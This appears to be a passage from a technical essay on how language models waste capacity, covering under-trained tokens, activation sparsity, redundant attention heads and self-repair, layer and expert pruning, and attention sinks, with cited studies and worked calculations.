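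A model's vocabulary can also contain something close to dead units. Developers usually build the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, before they train the model, and often from different text. As a result, some tokens hardly ever occur in training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) explains that this keeps the model from forming stable representations of them. Such tokens, the most famous of which is "SolidGoldMagikarp", can make a model produce nonsense.

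Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used models' weights to find under-trained tokens. Many models have one table that turns tokens into numbers and another that turns numbers back into tokens. Training tends to shrink the first table's entries for tokens that never appear, so the method looks for unusually small entries there. If a model uses the same table for both jobs, the method looks for entries that resemble those of tokens known to be unused. Land and Bartolo then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that would make a model repeat any normal token. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%.

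Typically, 0.1% to 1% of the tokens in a model's vocabulary were under-trained. The count depended heavily on how well the tokenizer matched the training text. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers used the same dataset to train the tokenizer and the model, had 10 under-trained tokens. OLMo 7B, which used the same tokenizer but different training text, had 178.

Deleting under-trained tokens would barely shrink a model. If 1% of gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary were under-trained, those tokens would account for about 12 million parameters, or 0.01% of the model. Land and Bartolo see more waste in the vocabulary slots these tokens occupy. If common words or phrases filled those slots, the same text would take fewer tokens and so less computation.

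Developers already have ways to reduce the problem of under-trained tokens. *MUTANT* (2025) describes a tokenizer that fills the last tenth of its vocabulary with sequences of several words. A small Llama model trained with it had far fewer under-trained tokens than one with a standard tokenizer built from the same text. For finished models, *GlitchPatch* (2026) splits the affected text into different tokens without changing the model. In this case, unusually, knowing which units are unused is almost enough to choose a remedy. But developers can find those units with a script and a few prompts, without needing an agent to explain each token.

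### Why current models have no zeros to count

Voita's method doesn't carry over to most current models, because their neurons are almost never exactly off. Most use a gated design. The neuron computes two weighted sums of what it reads, the gate g and the up value u, and combines them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. It maps a gate value of 2 to 1.76, −1 to −0.27, and −5 to −0.03. The activation can get close to zero, but it is exactly zero only if one of the two sums is exactly zero.

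An engineer also can't treat every negative gate as "off". Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that the gate and up values can each be positive or negative, and that a neuron may do quite different things in the four cases. For instance, a gate of −1 and an up value of −3 produce a positive activation of 0.81. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a neuron that detects a pattern related to the word "again". The neuron normally removes this pattern, but in some contexts a negative SiLU value causes it to strengthen the pattern instead.

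Small negative values can also matter to the whole model. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that models became much worse at grammar when the negative inputs to the activation function were set to zero in a small group of neurons with unusual output distributions. Doing the same to a much larger number of ordinary neurons left the models' grammar largely intact. A script that looked only for strong positive activations could have listed some of the neurons important for grammar as wasted.

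Researchers now tend to measure how many activations a model can do without on each token, rather than count dead neurons. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) rank the activations by absolute value, keep the largest until they make up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. For example, if ten activations have absolute values of 5, 3, 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the total is 10. The first three make up 90% of it, so with a chosen share of 90% the other seven are set to zero and the sparsity is 70%. A model's critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99% of its accuracy.

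Critical sparsity tended to rise with model size, and the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, reached levels comparable to those of ordinary models. It also varied with the task. LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in a whole text over several passes, could lose 83% of its activations on a test of physical common sense but only 51% on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to. A threshold chosen on one kind of text may therefore be too high for another.

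None of this means that most neurons are dead. If a layer has 100 neurons and each fires strongly on a different 1% of tokens, 99% of activations are weak on any given token, but the model needs every neuron. Similarly, a neuron that isn't needed for one task may be needed for other tasks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that about 200 neurons are enough for Llama 3.1 8B to make verbs agree with their subjects, with all other neurons held at their average, but this result applies only to verb agreement.

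Permanently removing neurons does more damage. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) tested this on Llama-3.2-1B by measuring the loss on Python code, a narrow domain that might not seem to need many of the neurons. The loss rose quickly even when only a small share was removed. Further training soon recovered much of the lost performance, but after that training, removing the neurons with the lowest estimated importance worked no better than removing neurons at random. This suggests that carefully selecting which neurons to remove may have little benefit, although the evidence comes from one small model and one way of estimating importance.

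### Removing the weakest activations

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, whose neuron descriptions for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B appear in the previous section, also removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's experts each time it processed a text. The loss rose by only 2.9%.

The weakest activations differ from token to token, so they don't identify neurons that could be deleted, and all the weights have to stay in memory. Skipping these activations could save only computation, and the order of the steps makes that difficult. We therefore can't conclude that 92% of the work in the experts is waste.

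An expert does three large multiplications of about equal cost. The gate and up projections produce the two sums for each neuron, and the down projection writes the neurons' output back to the stream. To know which activations are weak, the model has to have computed them, and by then it has done the first two multiplications in full. Only the down projection can skip the weak ones. As a rough calculation, the saving is

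0.922 × 1/3 ≈ 0.31

or 31% of the experts' computation. The whole model saves less, because it also has attention and the token tables to run. If experts account for 70% of the parameters in use for one token, as in gpt-oss-120b, the total saving is about 22%.

Guessing which activations will be weak before computing them can save more computation. The simplest method computes the gate for every neuron and does the other two multiplications only where the gate is large. With perfect guesses, this would save 61% of the experts' computation. However, the gate alone predicts weak activations poorly, because a neuron with a small gate may have a large up value.

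Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, use a better predictor. It first makes a rough estimate of both sums for every neuron, using only the largest numbers in the input and copies of the weights that it stores at low precision. It then computes the neurons that seem to matter exactly, with the original weights. The estimate never enters the model's output, so an error in it does harm only if it leads to the wrong choice of neurons. As a share of the MLP's full cost, Prox saves

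s₂ − (2α/3)(1 − s₁)

where s₂ is the share of neurons it skips, s₁ the share of the input that the rough estimate ignores, and α the price of a low-precision multiplication relative to a full one, which Liu and colleagues put at one third. At their most aggressive setting the estimate ignores 70% of the input and costs 6.7% of the full MLP. Prox then skips about 77% of neurons and saves 70% of the computation.

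If a predictor that used equally little computation could pick out Goodfire's 92.2%, the saving would rise from 31% to about 85% of the experts' computation. This is an upper limit, because real predictors make mistakes. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, Prox's rough estimate agreed with the exact ranking on about 82% of the neurons to keep. When Prox saved 40% of the MLP's computation, the average test score of Qwen3-14B fell only from 77.9 to 77.6. At 70%, it fell to 74.8, and the score of the smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 71.1 to 58.7.

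The gain in speed is so far limited to certain uses. When models wrote a single reply at a time, Prox made them between 1.5 and 2 times faster at savings of 60% to 70%. It doesn't support the large batches companies usually use to serve customers. Batches are hard for any method of this kind because different tokens need different neurons. If each token needed a random 7.8% of an expert's neurons, 32 tokens together would need about 93% of them, and the chip would have to load nearly all the weights. In practice, the neurons that tokens need overlap more than they would at random. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) tries to exploit this overlap by scoring neurons for a whole batch and periodically choosing which to skip.

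Szatkowski and colleagues, writing before Prox, put the usual speedup from skipping activations at 1.3 to 1.5 times. They compare it with speculative decoding, in which a method that needs little compute drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Speculative decoding can make a model up to four times faster with no loss of quality. They recommend adding activation skipping to such methods, and mention that Google's Gemma 3n models already have layers designed for it.

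### What a 2.9% rise in loss costs

Whether any of these savings is worthwhile depends on how much a 2.9% rise in loss matters. Tigges and colleagues call the effect on the model's abilities modest. On OpenAI's scale, 2.9% of GPT-4's loss would be 0.026, or a third of the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The figure is also easy to confuse with one from Prox. Liu and colleagues found that with perfect selection, most of their models could skip 70% of neurons with less than a 3% rise in perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a 3% rise in perplexity adds about 0.03 to the loss. For a model with a loss of 2, that is a 1.5% rise, about half of Goodfire's.

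A more telling measure is how much training compute the rise throws away. Gao and colleagues used it in the GPT-4 test described in the first section. For a rough estimate, suppose that loss falls as training compute C grows, according to

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

A 2.9% rise in loss then corresponds to dividing the compute by

1.029^(1/0.05) = 1.029^20 ≈ 1.8

Removing the weak activations leaves a model that the developer could have trained with a little over half the compute. This result is sensitive to the exponent, which varies with the type of model and text. It also assumes that enough compute could reduce the loss to zero, but some of the loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict every next word. If half of it were unavoidable, the 2.9% would be 5.8% of the part that training can reduce, and the factor would be 3.1 with the same exponent, or 1.8 with an exponent of 0.1.

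This suggests a test for the Goodfire result. A company willing to accept 2.9% more loss could skip activations in its existing model or train a smaller model instead. If developers split extra compute equally between larger models and more text, model size grows with the square root of compute. A training run with 1.8 times less compute then produces a model about 25% smaller, which needs about 25% less computation per token. The table repeats the calculation for other exponents, ignoring unavoidable loss.

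| Exponent | Training compute lost (factor) | Saving per token from a smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.6 | 38% |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 25% |
| 0.07 | 1.5 | 18% |
| 0.10 | 1.3 | 13% |

Without a predictor, skipping weak activations saved about 22% of the whole model's computation. At an exponent of 0.05, the smaller model saves slightly more, and it also needs less memory and less computation to train. At 0.07 or above, skipping saves more, and it works on an existing model. With a perfect predictor, skipping would save about 60%, more than the smaller model does at any exponent in the table. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on the predictor. Prox chooses neurons by the estimated size of their activations, without any description of what they do.

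## Redundant components and what ablation hides

A component can be active on every token and still be unnecessary, because other components perform the same function or can take it over. The effect of pruning a component, or permanently removing it, depends on what else engineers remove and whether they retrain the model afterwards.

A part is removable alone if deleting only that part does little damage. A group of parts is removable together if deleting all of them at once does little damage. A group is removable after retraining if deleting it does serious damage that further training can repair. Ablation most easily finds parts that are removable alone, but deleting one head out of thousands saves little. To make a model cheaper, a company has to find whole groups it can delete.

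### Two heads that do the same work

Suppose a model has to complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". The model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Two attention heads each add 6 to the margin m, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". If only the two names are possible, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)).

| Heads removed | Margin | Loss |
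|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0.000006 |
| Either one | 6 | 0.0025 |
| Both | 0 | 0.69 |

Removing either head alone raises the loss by only 0.0025, so both would be listed as seemingly unnecessary. Removing both raises the loss by 0.69, about 140 times the sum of the separate effects, and the model can then only guess. One of the heads is unnecessary, but an engineer has to delete one and test again to find that the other has become essential.

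Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found a similar pattern in an English-to-French translation model. They removed heads one at a time from the part of the model that processes the English sentence. Only 8 of its 96 heads made a statistically significant difference to the translations, and removing four of those eight improved them. The other 88 heads (92%) each looked removable on their own. Michel and colleagues then removed increasing numbers of heads from the whole model, starting with those that scored lowest for importance. The translations stayed about as good until roughly 20% of the heads were gone, then quickly got much worse. For BERT, an early language model, the limit was about 40%. Even removing half of BERT's heads, which is past that limit, made it at most 17.5% faster.

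### Self-repair

In the toy case, the second head does the same thing whether or not the first is there, but in real models the remaining components often behave differently after an ablation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finds the missing name in sentences like the one about Mary and John at the store. A few "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. Backup heads don't normally copy the name in these sentences, but they start to when the name movers are ablated.

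For this case, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a normal margin of 2.57 between the right and the wrong name. Removing the three main name-mover heads changes the margin by only 0.28, or 11%, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it on a larger scale while trying to automate ablation, using a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model and 1,209 prompts about facts. When they overwrote the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Some later MLPs that normally lower the logit of the model's favoured token also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together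 restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that contributed 1.0 to the logit would reduce it by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text. They measured

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution to it

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in models of various sizes and families, but it was partial and very uneven. For the same head, later components made up for almost none of the loss on some tokens and overcompensated on others.

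Perhaps 30% of the self-repair was purely arithmetical and did not involve another component taking over the removed head's function. Before the final step, a model divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the output.

Self-repair makes ablation a biased measure of importance, but ablation can still identify the most important components. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate seldom changes which ones rank highest. Ablation is less reliable for finding waste, because near the bottom of the ranking a component with a good backup is hard to tell from a useless one.

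Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that backups switch on at all. In four models that had to judge statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, they turned it down in steps, through zero and on to its opposite, and measured what later components contributed at each step. A backup that switches on would stay flat until the signal fell below some level. Most of the components followed a straight line instead:

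contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal (1 is normal, 0 is none), "own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to it. Of 81 components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had a negative γ. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. With own = 2 and γ = −3, a component contributes −1 in normal use and 2 when the signal is removed. The component follows the same rule in both cases, although the change looks like a backup switching on. The proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere, because the 81 were chosen for writing words like "true" and "false".

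An engineer would treat backups and counterweights differently. An idle backup contributes nothing on the text tested, so deleting it does no harm there as long as the main component stays. A counterweight affects the output all the time. If one component adds 10 to a logit and a counterweight subtracts 7, a single component that adds 3 might replace both, unless the counterweight has a use of its own. *Interpretability in the Wild* speculates that the heads in GPT-2 small that push against the right name help the model hedge and so avoid a very high loss when it is wrong.

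Whole layers also counteract each other without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally large, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one.

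Patrawala and colleagues find this puzzling because it seems inefficient, since whatever the next layer erases can have helped only that layer. But the pattern was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B, began to appear about a fifth of the way through, and grew stronger from then on. They suggest that each layer proposes features and the next rejects the unsuitable ones. If so, a model that couldn't do this might be worse, even though an agent might well report the pattern as waste.

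### How many tests it takes, and whether agents help

If redundancy is a property of groups, detecting it requires testing groups. The table shows how many groups of heads there are in a model with 1,000 heads, and how long testing them would take on one GPU at ten seconds per test.

| Heads removed at once | Possible groups | One GPU | 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 10 seconds |
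| 2 | 499,500 | 58 days | 1.4 hours |
| 3 | 166 million | 53 years | 19 days |
| 11 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | – | – |

A large company could test every pair of components and perhaps every group of three, but never every group of eleven, the number of main and backup name movers in GPT-2 small. More agents would not change this, because the limit is GPU time and a script can choose which group to test next. Agents would help only if they could pick out the few groups worth testing.

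Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by starting with a group of heads already believed to be important. They ablate each of the other heads twice, once with the group in place and once without it, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows when the group is removed. For the three name movers in GPT-2 small, this takes 284 runs of the model on a set of prompts. The method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model and 50% for chance.

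The paper also proves that sometimes no measurement of single components in the intact model can distinguish an idle backup from an irrelevant component. So a company could thoroughly inspect every head separately and still miss some of the backups.

The result depends on the starting group. When Gong and colleagues started from other groups of three heads at a similar depth, whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell from 94% to 40%. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible groups of three heads, so descriptions of what heads do could help in choosing one. An agent that knew which heads copy names could remove those first and look for their backups. GPT-2 small would be a poor model for testing this, though, because an agent may already know the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reproduces a response in which GPT-5 recites the published name-copying circuit, including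 a backup head.

A script may also be able to produce a shortlist. Using only the weights, Ahmad and colleagues measured the similarity between what the main neurons write to the residual stream and what later components read from it. This similarity predicted fairly well how strongly each component would respond (rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the model). It doesn't predict whether the response is positive or negative, but it could reduce millions of pairs to a manageable number.

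AI systems can already find some problems that involve several parts. In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026), researchers damaged an attention head, the scale of two MLP layers and some MLP columns in five small models, three times each. A language model located the damage in all 15 cases. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that repaired a damaged copy of itself. Its first guesses were wrong, so it measured all the output matrices of a certain kind and found that one in layer 30 measured far higher than the rest. But researchers had planted this damage, and it left unusually large values in the weights, whereas a redundant head may look normal.

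*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) notes that the damage from removing several layers together generally differs from the sum of their separate effects, which is why engineers use elaborate search methods. It argues, however, that the calibration set-up, including the text used to measure the damage, matters more than the search method. Even a large number of agents would choose the wrong layers if they all measured the damage on unsuitable text.

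### Removing whole layers

The best-known evidence that large models contain redundant layers comes from question-answering tests. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) found the block of layers that changed the direction of the residual stream least, removed it, and briefly trained the model to repair the damage. Llama-2-70B could lose up to about half of its layers before its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell to the level of guessing. The limit was about 35% for Mistral 7B and 20% for the Qwen models.

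Other measures showed damage after far fewer layers were removed, so layers that were redundant for the exam still mattered for other tasks. Even after retraining, the loss on ordinary text rose steadily with the number of layers removed, and scores on mathematical word problems fell after any removal.

In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed 27% of Llama-2-7B without retraining it. Its MMLU score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score for summarising news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7. The average over all 13 tests was still 86% of the original, so someone looking only at the average would not see that the model could no longer write a summary.

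A multiple-choice test only requires the model to rank a few prewritten answers, whereas in a long answer the model has to build on its own words, so small errors accumulate. If the damage gives each token a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, a one-token answer has a 99.9% chance of being unharmed, but a 5,000-token answer has only a 0.7% chance.

Models that reason at length before answering are especially vulnerable to losing layers. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*. Its MMLU score declined gradually, but its score on 30 competition mathematics problems was close to zero once 10% of the layers were gone. Another model lost a single layer and got stuck repeating that 17 divides 83521 − 17. Further training on 10,000 worked solutions helped, but the pruned models still fell further behind the original the longer they were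 allowed to reason.

Accumulating errors are only part of the explanation. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer, so errors could not accumulate over a long answer. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B still made it substantially less accurate. Summaries were much less sensitive to the loss of one layer. An agent that tested layers on summaries would probably have listed some layers needed for arithmetic as redundant.

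Shrestha and colleagues also tested how much retraining can repair. They removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and trained the rest on answers written by the intact model. The pruned model kept about 90% of the original's performance on tasks that require choosing an answer, but only 63% on tasks that require writing one. When they trained it on mathematical word problems, its score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, well below the original 79.3%. They had only one GPU, and they don't claim that a company with far more data and compute would also fail to restore the lost performance.

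### Removing experts

Current models are a better target for pruning. Deleting half the experts in gpt-oss-120b would save almost half its memory. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) ranked experts by how much each contributed on the tokens the router sent to it, then deleted the lowest. Removing half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 reduced coding accuracy by at most 2%.

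Merging two experts that do similar work is often no safer than deleting one, and Lasby and colleagues explain why. Suppose the router mixes two experts 90:10 on some tokens and 10:90 on others. A merged expert has one fixed blend, perhaps 50:50, which is wrong in both cases. After a deletion, the router can still control each remaining expert separately, and tokens that were never routed to the deleted expert are unaffected.

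The same deletion method lowered scores more on everyday commercial tasks. In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) tested it on five tasks from Hostinger, a web-hosting company, with 2,000 examples of each. The table shows the share of its original score that Qwen3-30B kept. "Short answers" covers three tasks, including sorting products into categories, and "longer writing" covers two, writing domain descriptions and marketing emails.

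| Treatment of experts | Short answers | Longer writing |
|---|---|---|
| 25% deleted | 101.5% | 93.6% |
| 50% deleted | 99.1% | 70.3% |
| 25% merged into others | 97.7% | 62.5% |
| 50% merged into others | 98.2% | 51.8% |

Half the experts seem unnecessary when judged by short answers, but deleting them lowered the score on longer writing by 30%. The models that Lasby and colleagues pruned were 16 to 33 times larger and may have had more redundancy, and writing code is only one kind of task. Wherever the emails got significantly worse, at least 90% of the loss came from failures of form, such as invalid code, layouts that broke on a phone and text that ran on without stopping.

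This is also a reason to be cautious about newer methods. *DPMA* (2026) learns which experts to delete and which to merge. With 75% fewer experts, it beats the best competing method by up to 6.7 percentage points, but all the benchmarks are multiple-choice.

There is less evidence about rare knowledge. Lasby and colleagues' score averages only over the tokens that reach an expert, so an expert that is seldom used but important when used can still rank highly. But the expert's subject has to come up in the calibration text. Rasymas and Kvedaras used about 3 million tokens, and a subject that comes up once in ten million tokens has a 74% chance of being absent from a sample of that size.

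The closest thing to a direct test involves languages other than English. Rasymas and Kvedaras cite work by Wen and colleagues in which a pruned model could still recognise the right answer but no longer produce it for 12% of questions in English and 34% to 50% in other languages. In Rasymas and Kvedaras's own tests, most of the failed domain descriptions in other languages began with an English phrase copied from the prompt.

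### Redundancy worth keeping

Some redundancy may be useful during training even if the finished model could do without it. McGrath and colleagues observe that a model in normal use never loses a layer, so the ability to cope with such a loss looks like a waste of parameters. Researchers had suspected that this ability came from dropout, a training technique that randomly turns off parts of a network so that the rest learn to work without them, but the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout. They conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks a component and that a model with backups recovers better, but nobody has confirmed this.

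Michel and colleagues provide some evidence that heads become redundant only during training. They pruned a smaller translation model at different stages of training. In the first two passes through the data, the score fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so nearly all the heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85% to 90% of its score. The extra heads may have helped the model learn, so being able to remove them later doesn't show that it should have had 40% fewer heads from the start.

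A backup component may also have a main function in other contexts. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup name movers in GPT-2 small copy names on other kinds of text. They are inactive only in the task they are known for, so an agent that examined heads one task at a time could easily mistake them for mere backups.

### Pruning a large model or training a small one

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, compared pruning a larger model with training a small one from scratch. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, pruned it to about 4.5 billion parameters, and trained it on another 50 billion tokens. They also trained models from scratch in the same shapes as the pruned ones, using either 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests for some of the pruning methods.

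| What the method removes | Pruned, then retrained | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron-depth) | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Neurons and stream width (Minitron-width) | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Heads and neurons (FLAP) | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

Xu and colleagues found that pruning a model beat training one from scratch on 50 billion tokens, but the advantage vanished when they removed 81% of the model. Training from scratch on 250 billion tokens beat removing whole layers or narrowing the model. Removing individual weights still beat training from scratch, but it saves little time on ordinary hardware.

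Training a larger model takes more compute per token, so two training runs with the same number of tokens can use different amounts of compute. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the pruning route took about 1.6 times as much as training a small model on 250 billion tokens. A company that wants only a small model should usually train one directly. A company that already has the large model needs only the last 50 billion tokens of training, which take a fifth of the compute of training the small model from scratch, and gets a similar result. But the eight tests mostly involve choosing between given answers, so they may miss the kind of damage that Shrestha and colleagues found.

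The comparison also bears on whether pruning can guide the design of new models. Xu and colleagues cite a 2019 study of image networks, which concluded that the real value of removing whole components lay in the remaining architecture, not the weights. Their own results give little support for this in language models. Of the methods that remove whole components, FLAP produced the best pruned model, but its architecture had the lowest accuracy when trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens. The components that a trained model can lose with the least harm may therefore not be the ones to leave out of a new model, though the differences are only one or two percentage points and the order could easily change in another experiment.

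## Misallocated capacity

Deleting parts of a trained model shows only which parts that model can do without. A model might need every part and still use its parameters badly, because a different design could have achieved more with as many parameters.

To define misallocated capacity exactly, let L(d, B) be the held-out loss of a model with design d (its architecture and training method) and budget B (its parameters, computation and training text). Design d misallocates capacity if another design d′ would reach a lower loss on the same budget. The amount lost is

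L(d, B) − L(d′, B)

By this definition almost every model misallocates some capacity, since nobody has found the best possible design.

Inspecting one trained model can't show how much capacity it misallocates, because that depends on a comparison with a model that nobody has trained yet. Suppose an agent finds an attention head that gives half of its attention to the first token of every text, whatever that token is. Half of the head's work might be wasted. Or the head might need somewhere to put unused attention, and the first token might work as well as anything else. Or it might need such a place, but an architecture that provided a better one could have a lower loss. The head would look the same in all three cases. If blocking attention to the first token damaged the model, that would show that the head needs the token, but not whether another design would work better.

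### Attention that goes to the first token

Heads like this are common. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token received 46.7% of all attention in one model, and 83% in one of that model's layers. Tokens that attract attention in this way are called attention sinks, which Xiao and colleagues formally identified in 2023.

The usual explanation starts from the formula for attention weights. A head gives each token j a score sⱼ and turns the scores into weights:

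weightⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / Σ e^(sₖ)

An attention head's weights are always positive and add up to one, so the head can't attend to nothing. It can instead reduce its output by attending to a sink token, from which it reads very little. If 90% of its attention goes to the sink, its output shrinks to about a tenth. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* credits this account with motivating a series of changes to attention.

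Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how models create these sinks. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second of 32 layers writes extremely large values, known as massive activations, to a few places in the first token's residual stream. They stay there until layer 31 writes the opposite values and cancels them. Each layer in between rescales its input h, a list of n numbers, to a standard size:

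rescaled h = √n × h / ‖h‖

RMS normalization makes inputs that share a massive activation almost identical. For example, it turns (3000, 1, 2) into about (1.73, 0.0006, 0.0012) and (3000, −4, 5) into about (1.73, −0.0023, 0.0029). This similarity gives attention heads a fixed target for unneeded attention. In seven models, at least 98% of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when they came first in a text, but they rarely did so elsewhere.

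An agent looking for waste would probably report the nearly half of attention that carries little information and the layer that cancels what another wrote. But simply removing the large activations makes models worse. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training 2-billion-parameter models failed when activations were capped at 100, and that a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006.

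A better approach is to give heads another way to do nothing. OpenAI's gpt-oss adds a learned number b to each head's formula:

weightⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^b + Σ e^(sₖ))

If two tokens have scores of 0 and the learned term b is 2.9, each token gets 5% of the attention, and the other 90% goes to b and adds nothing to the output. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found neither attention sinks on real tokens nor massive activations in gpt-oss. This shows that the learned term took over the sink's function, but measuring any gain would require training a second gpt-oss without it.

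Qiu, Wang and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, did make such comparisons. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a value between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token, so the head's output can be reduced without an attention sink. They compared the gate with other ways of adding parameters to a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. The last column is calculated from their perplexities.

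| Change to the model | Added parameters | Perplexity | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.026 | – |
| 48 attention heads per layer instead of 32 | 201 million | 5.953 | 0.012 |
| Four more experts per layer | 400 million | 5.964 | 0.010 |
| One gate value per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 0.040 |
| A gate value for every number in a head's output | 201 million | 5.761 | 0.045 |

Adding 201 million parameters as gates lowered the loss almost four times as much as adding them as more heads. This is direct evidence of misallocation, and obtaining it required training all of these models.

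The gate also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, training on a trillion tokens failed at a high learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) without the gate, but succeeded with it. The best gated model had a perplexity of 7.08, compared with 7.36 for the best ungated one, which had the same number of parameters.

The effect was larger on long texts. The researchers trained models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended the limit to 128,000 by changing how the models represent positions. On RULER, a test of how well models handle long texts, the gated and ungated models scored about the same at 32,000 tokens before the extension (79.8 and 79.5). After it, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ungated one 31.7. The researchers suspect that sinks adapt poorly to the change in how positions are represented, but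 they have no rigorous explanation.

Reductions in loss may shrink with longer training. In a 28-layer model, the gate lowered the loss by 0.013 after 400 billion tokens and by 0.008 after 3.5 trillion, though the training settings also differed. By the rough rule applied earlier to Goodfire's result, a reduction of 0.008 is equivalent to about 9% more training compute, and the reduction of 0.045 in the table is equivalent to about 66% more.

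Removing the sink also explains only part of the gain. One version of the gate could only take values between 0.5 and 1, so it couldn't turn a head off. The first token still got 45% of the attention, but perplexity fell to 5.90, which corresponds to almost half of the full gate's improvement in loss. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute this part to the gate's nonlinearity, which lets the model compute things that two consecutive linear steps can't.

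Sinks are also a poor sign of wasted capacity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with various settings and found that better training usually produced more sinks. Raising the learning rate from one that was too low to the best one increased their measure of sink frequency from 18.6% to 51.5% and lowered perplexity from 11.8 to 10.0. An agent that counted sinks as waste would have judged the better model more wasteful. Adding a rescaling step cut the largest activations from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, but left sinks about as common as before.

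The two teams got different results when they replaced the usual rescaling with a function applied to each number separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw almost no change in perplexity, whereas Qiu, Huang and colleagues saw the loss rise from 1.96 to 2.22. The latter team's altered model trained successfully only at a learning rate about 8.6 times lower than the standard model's. The result of comparing two designs can therefore depend on how well the training settings suit each one.

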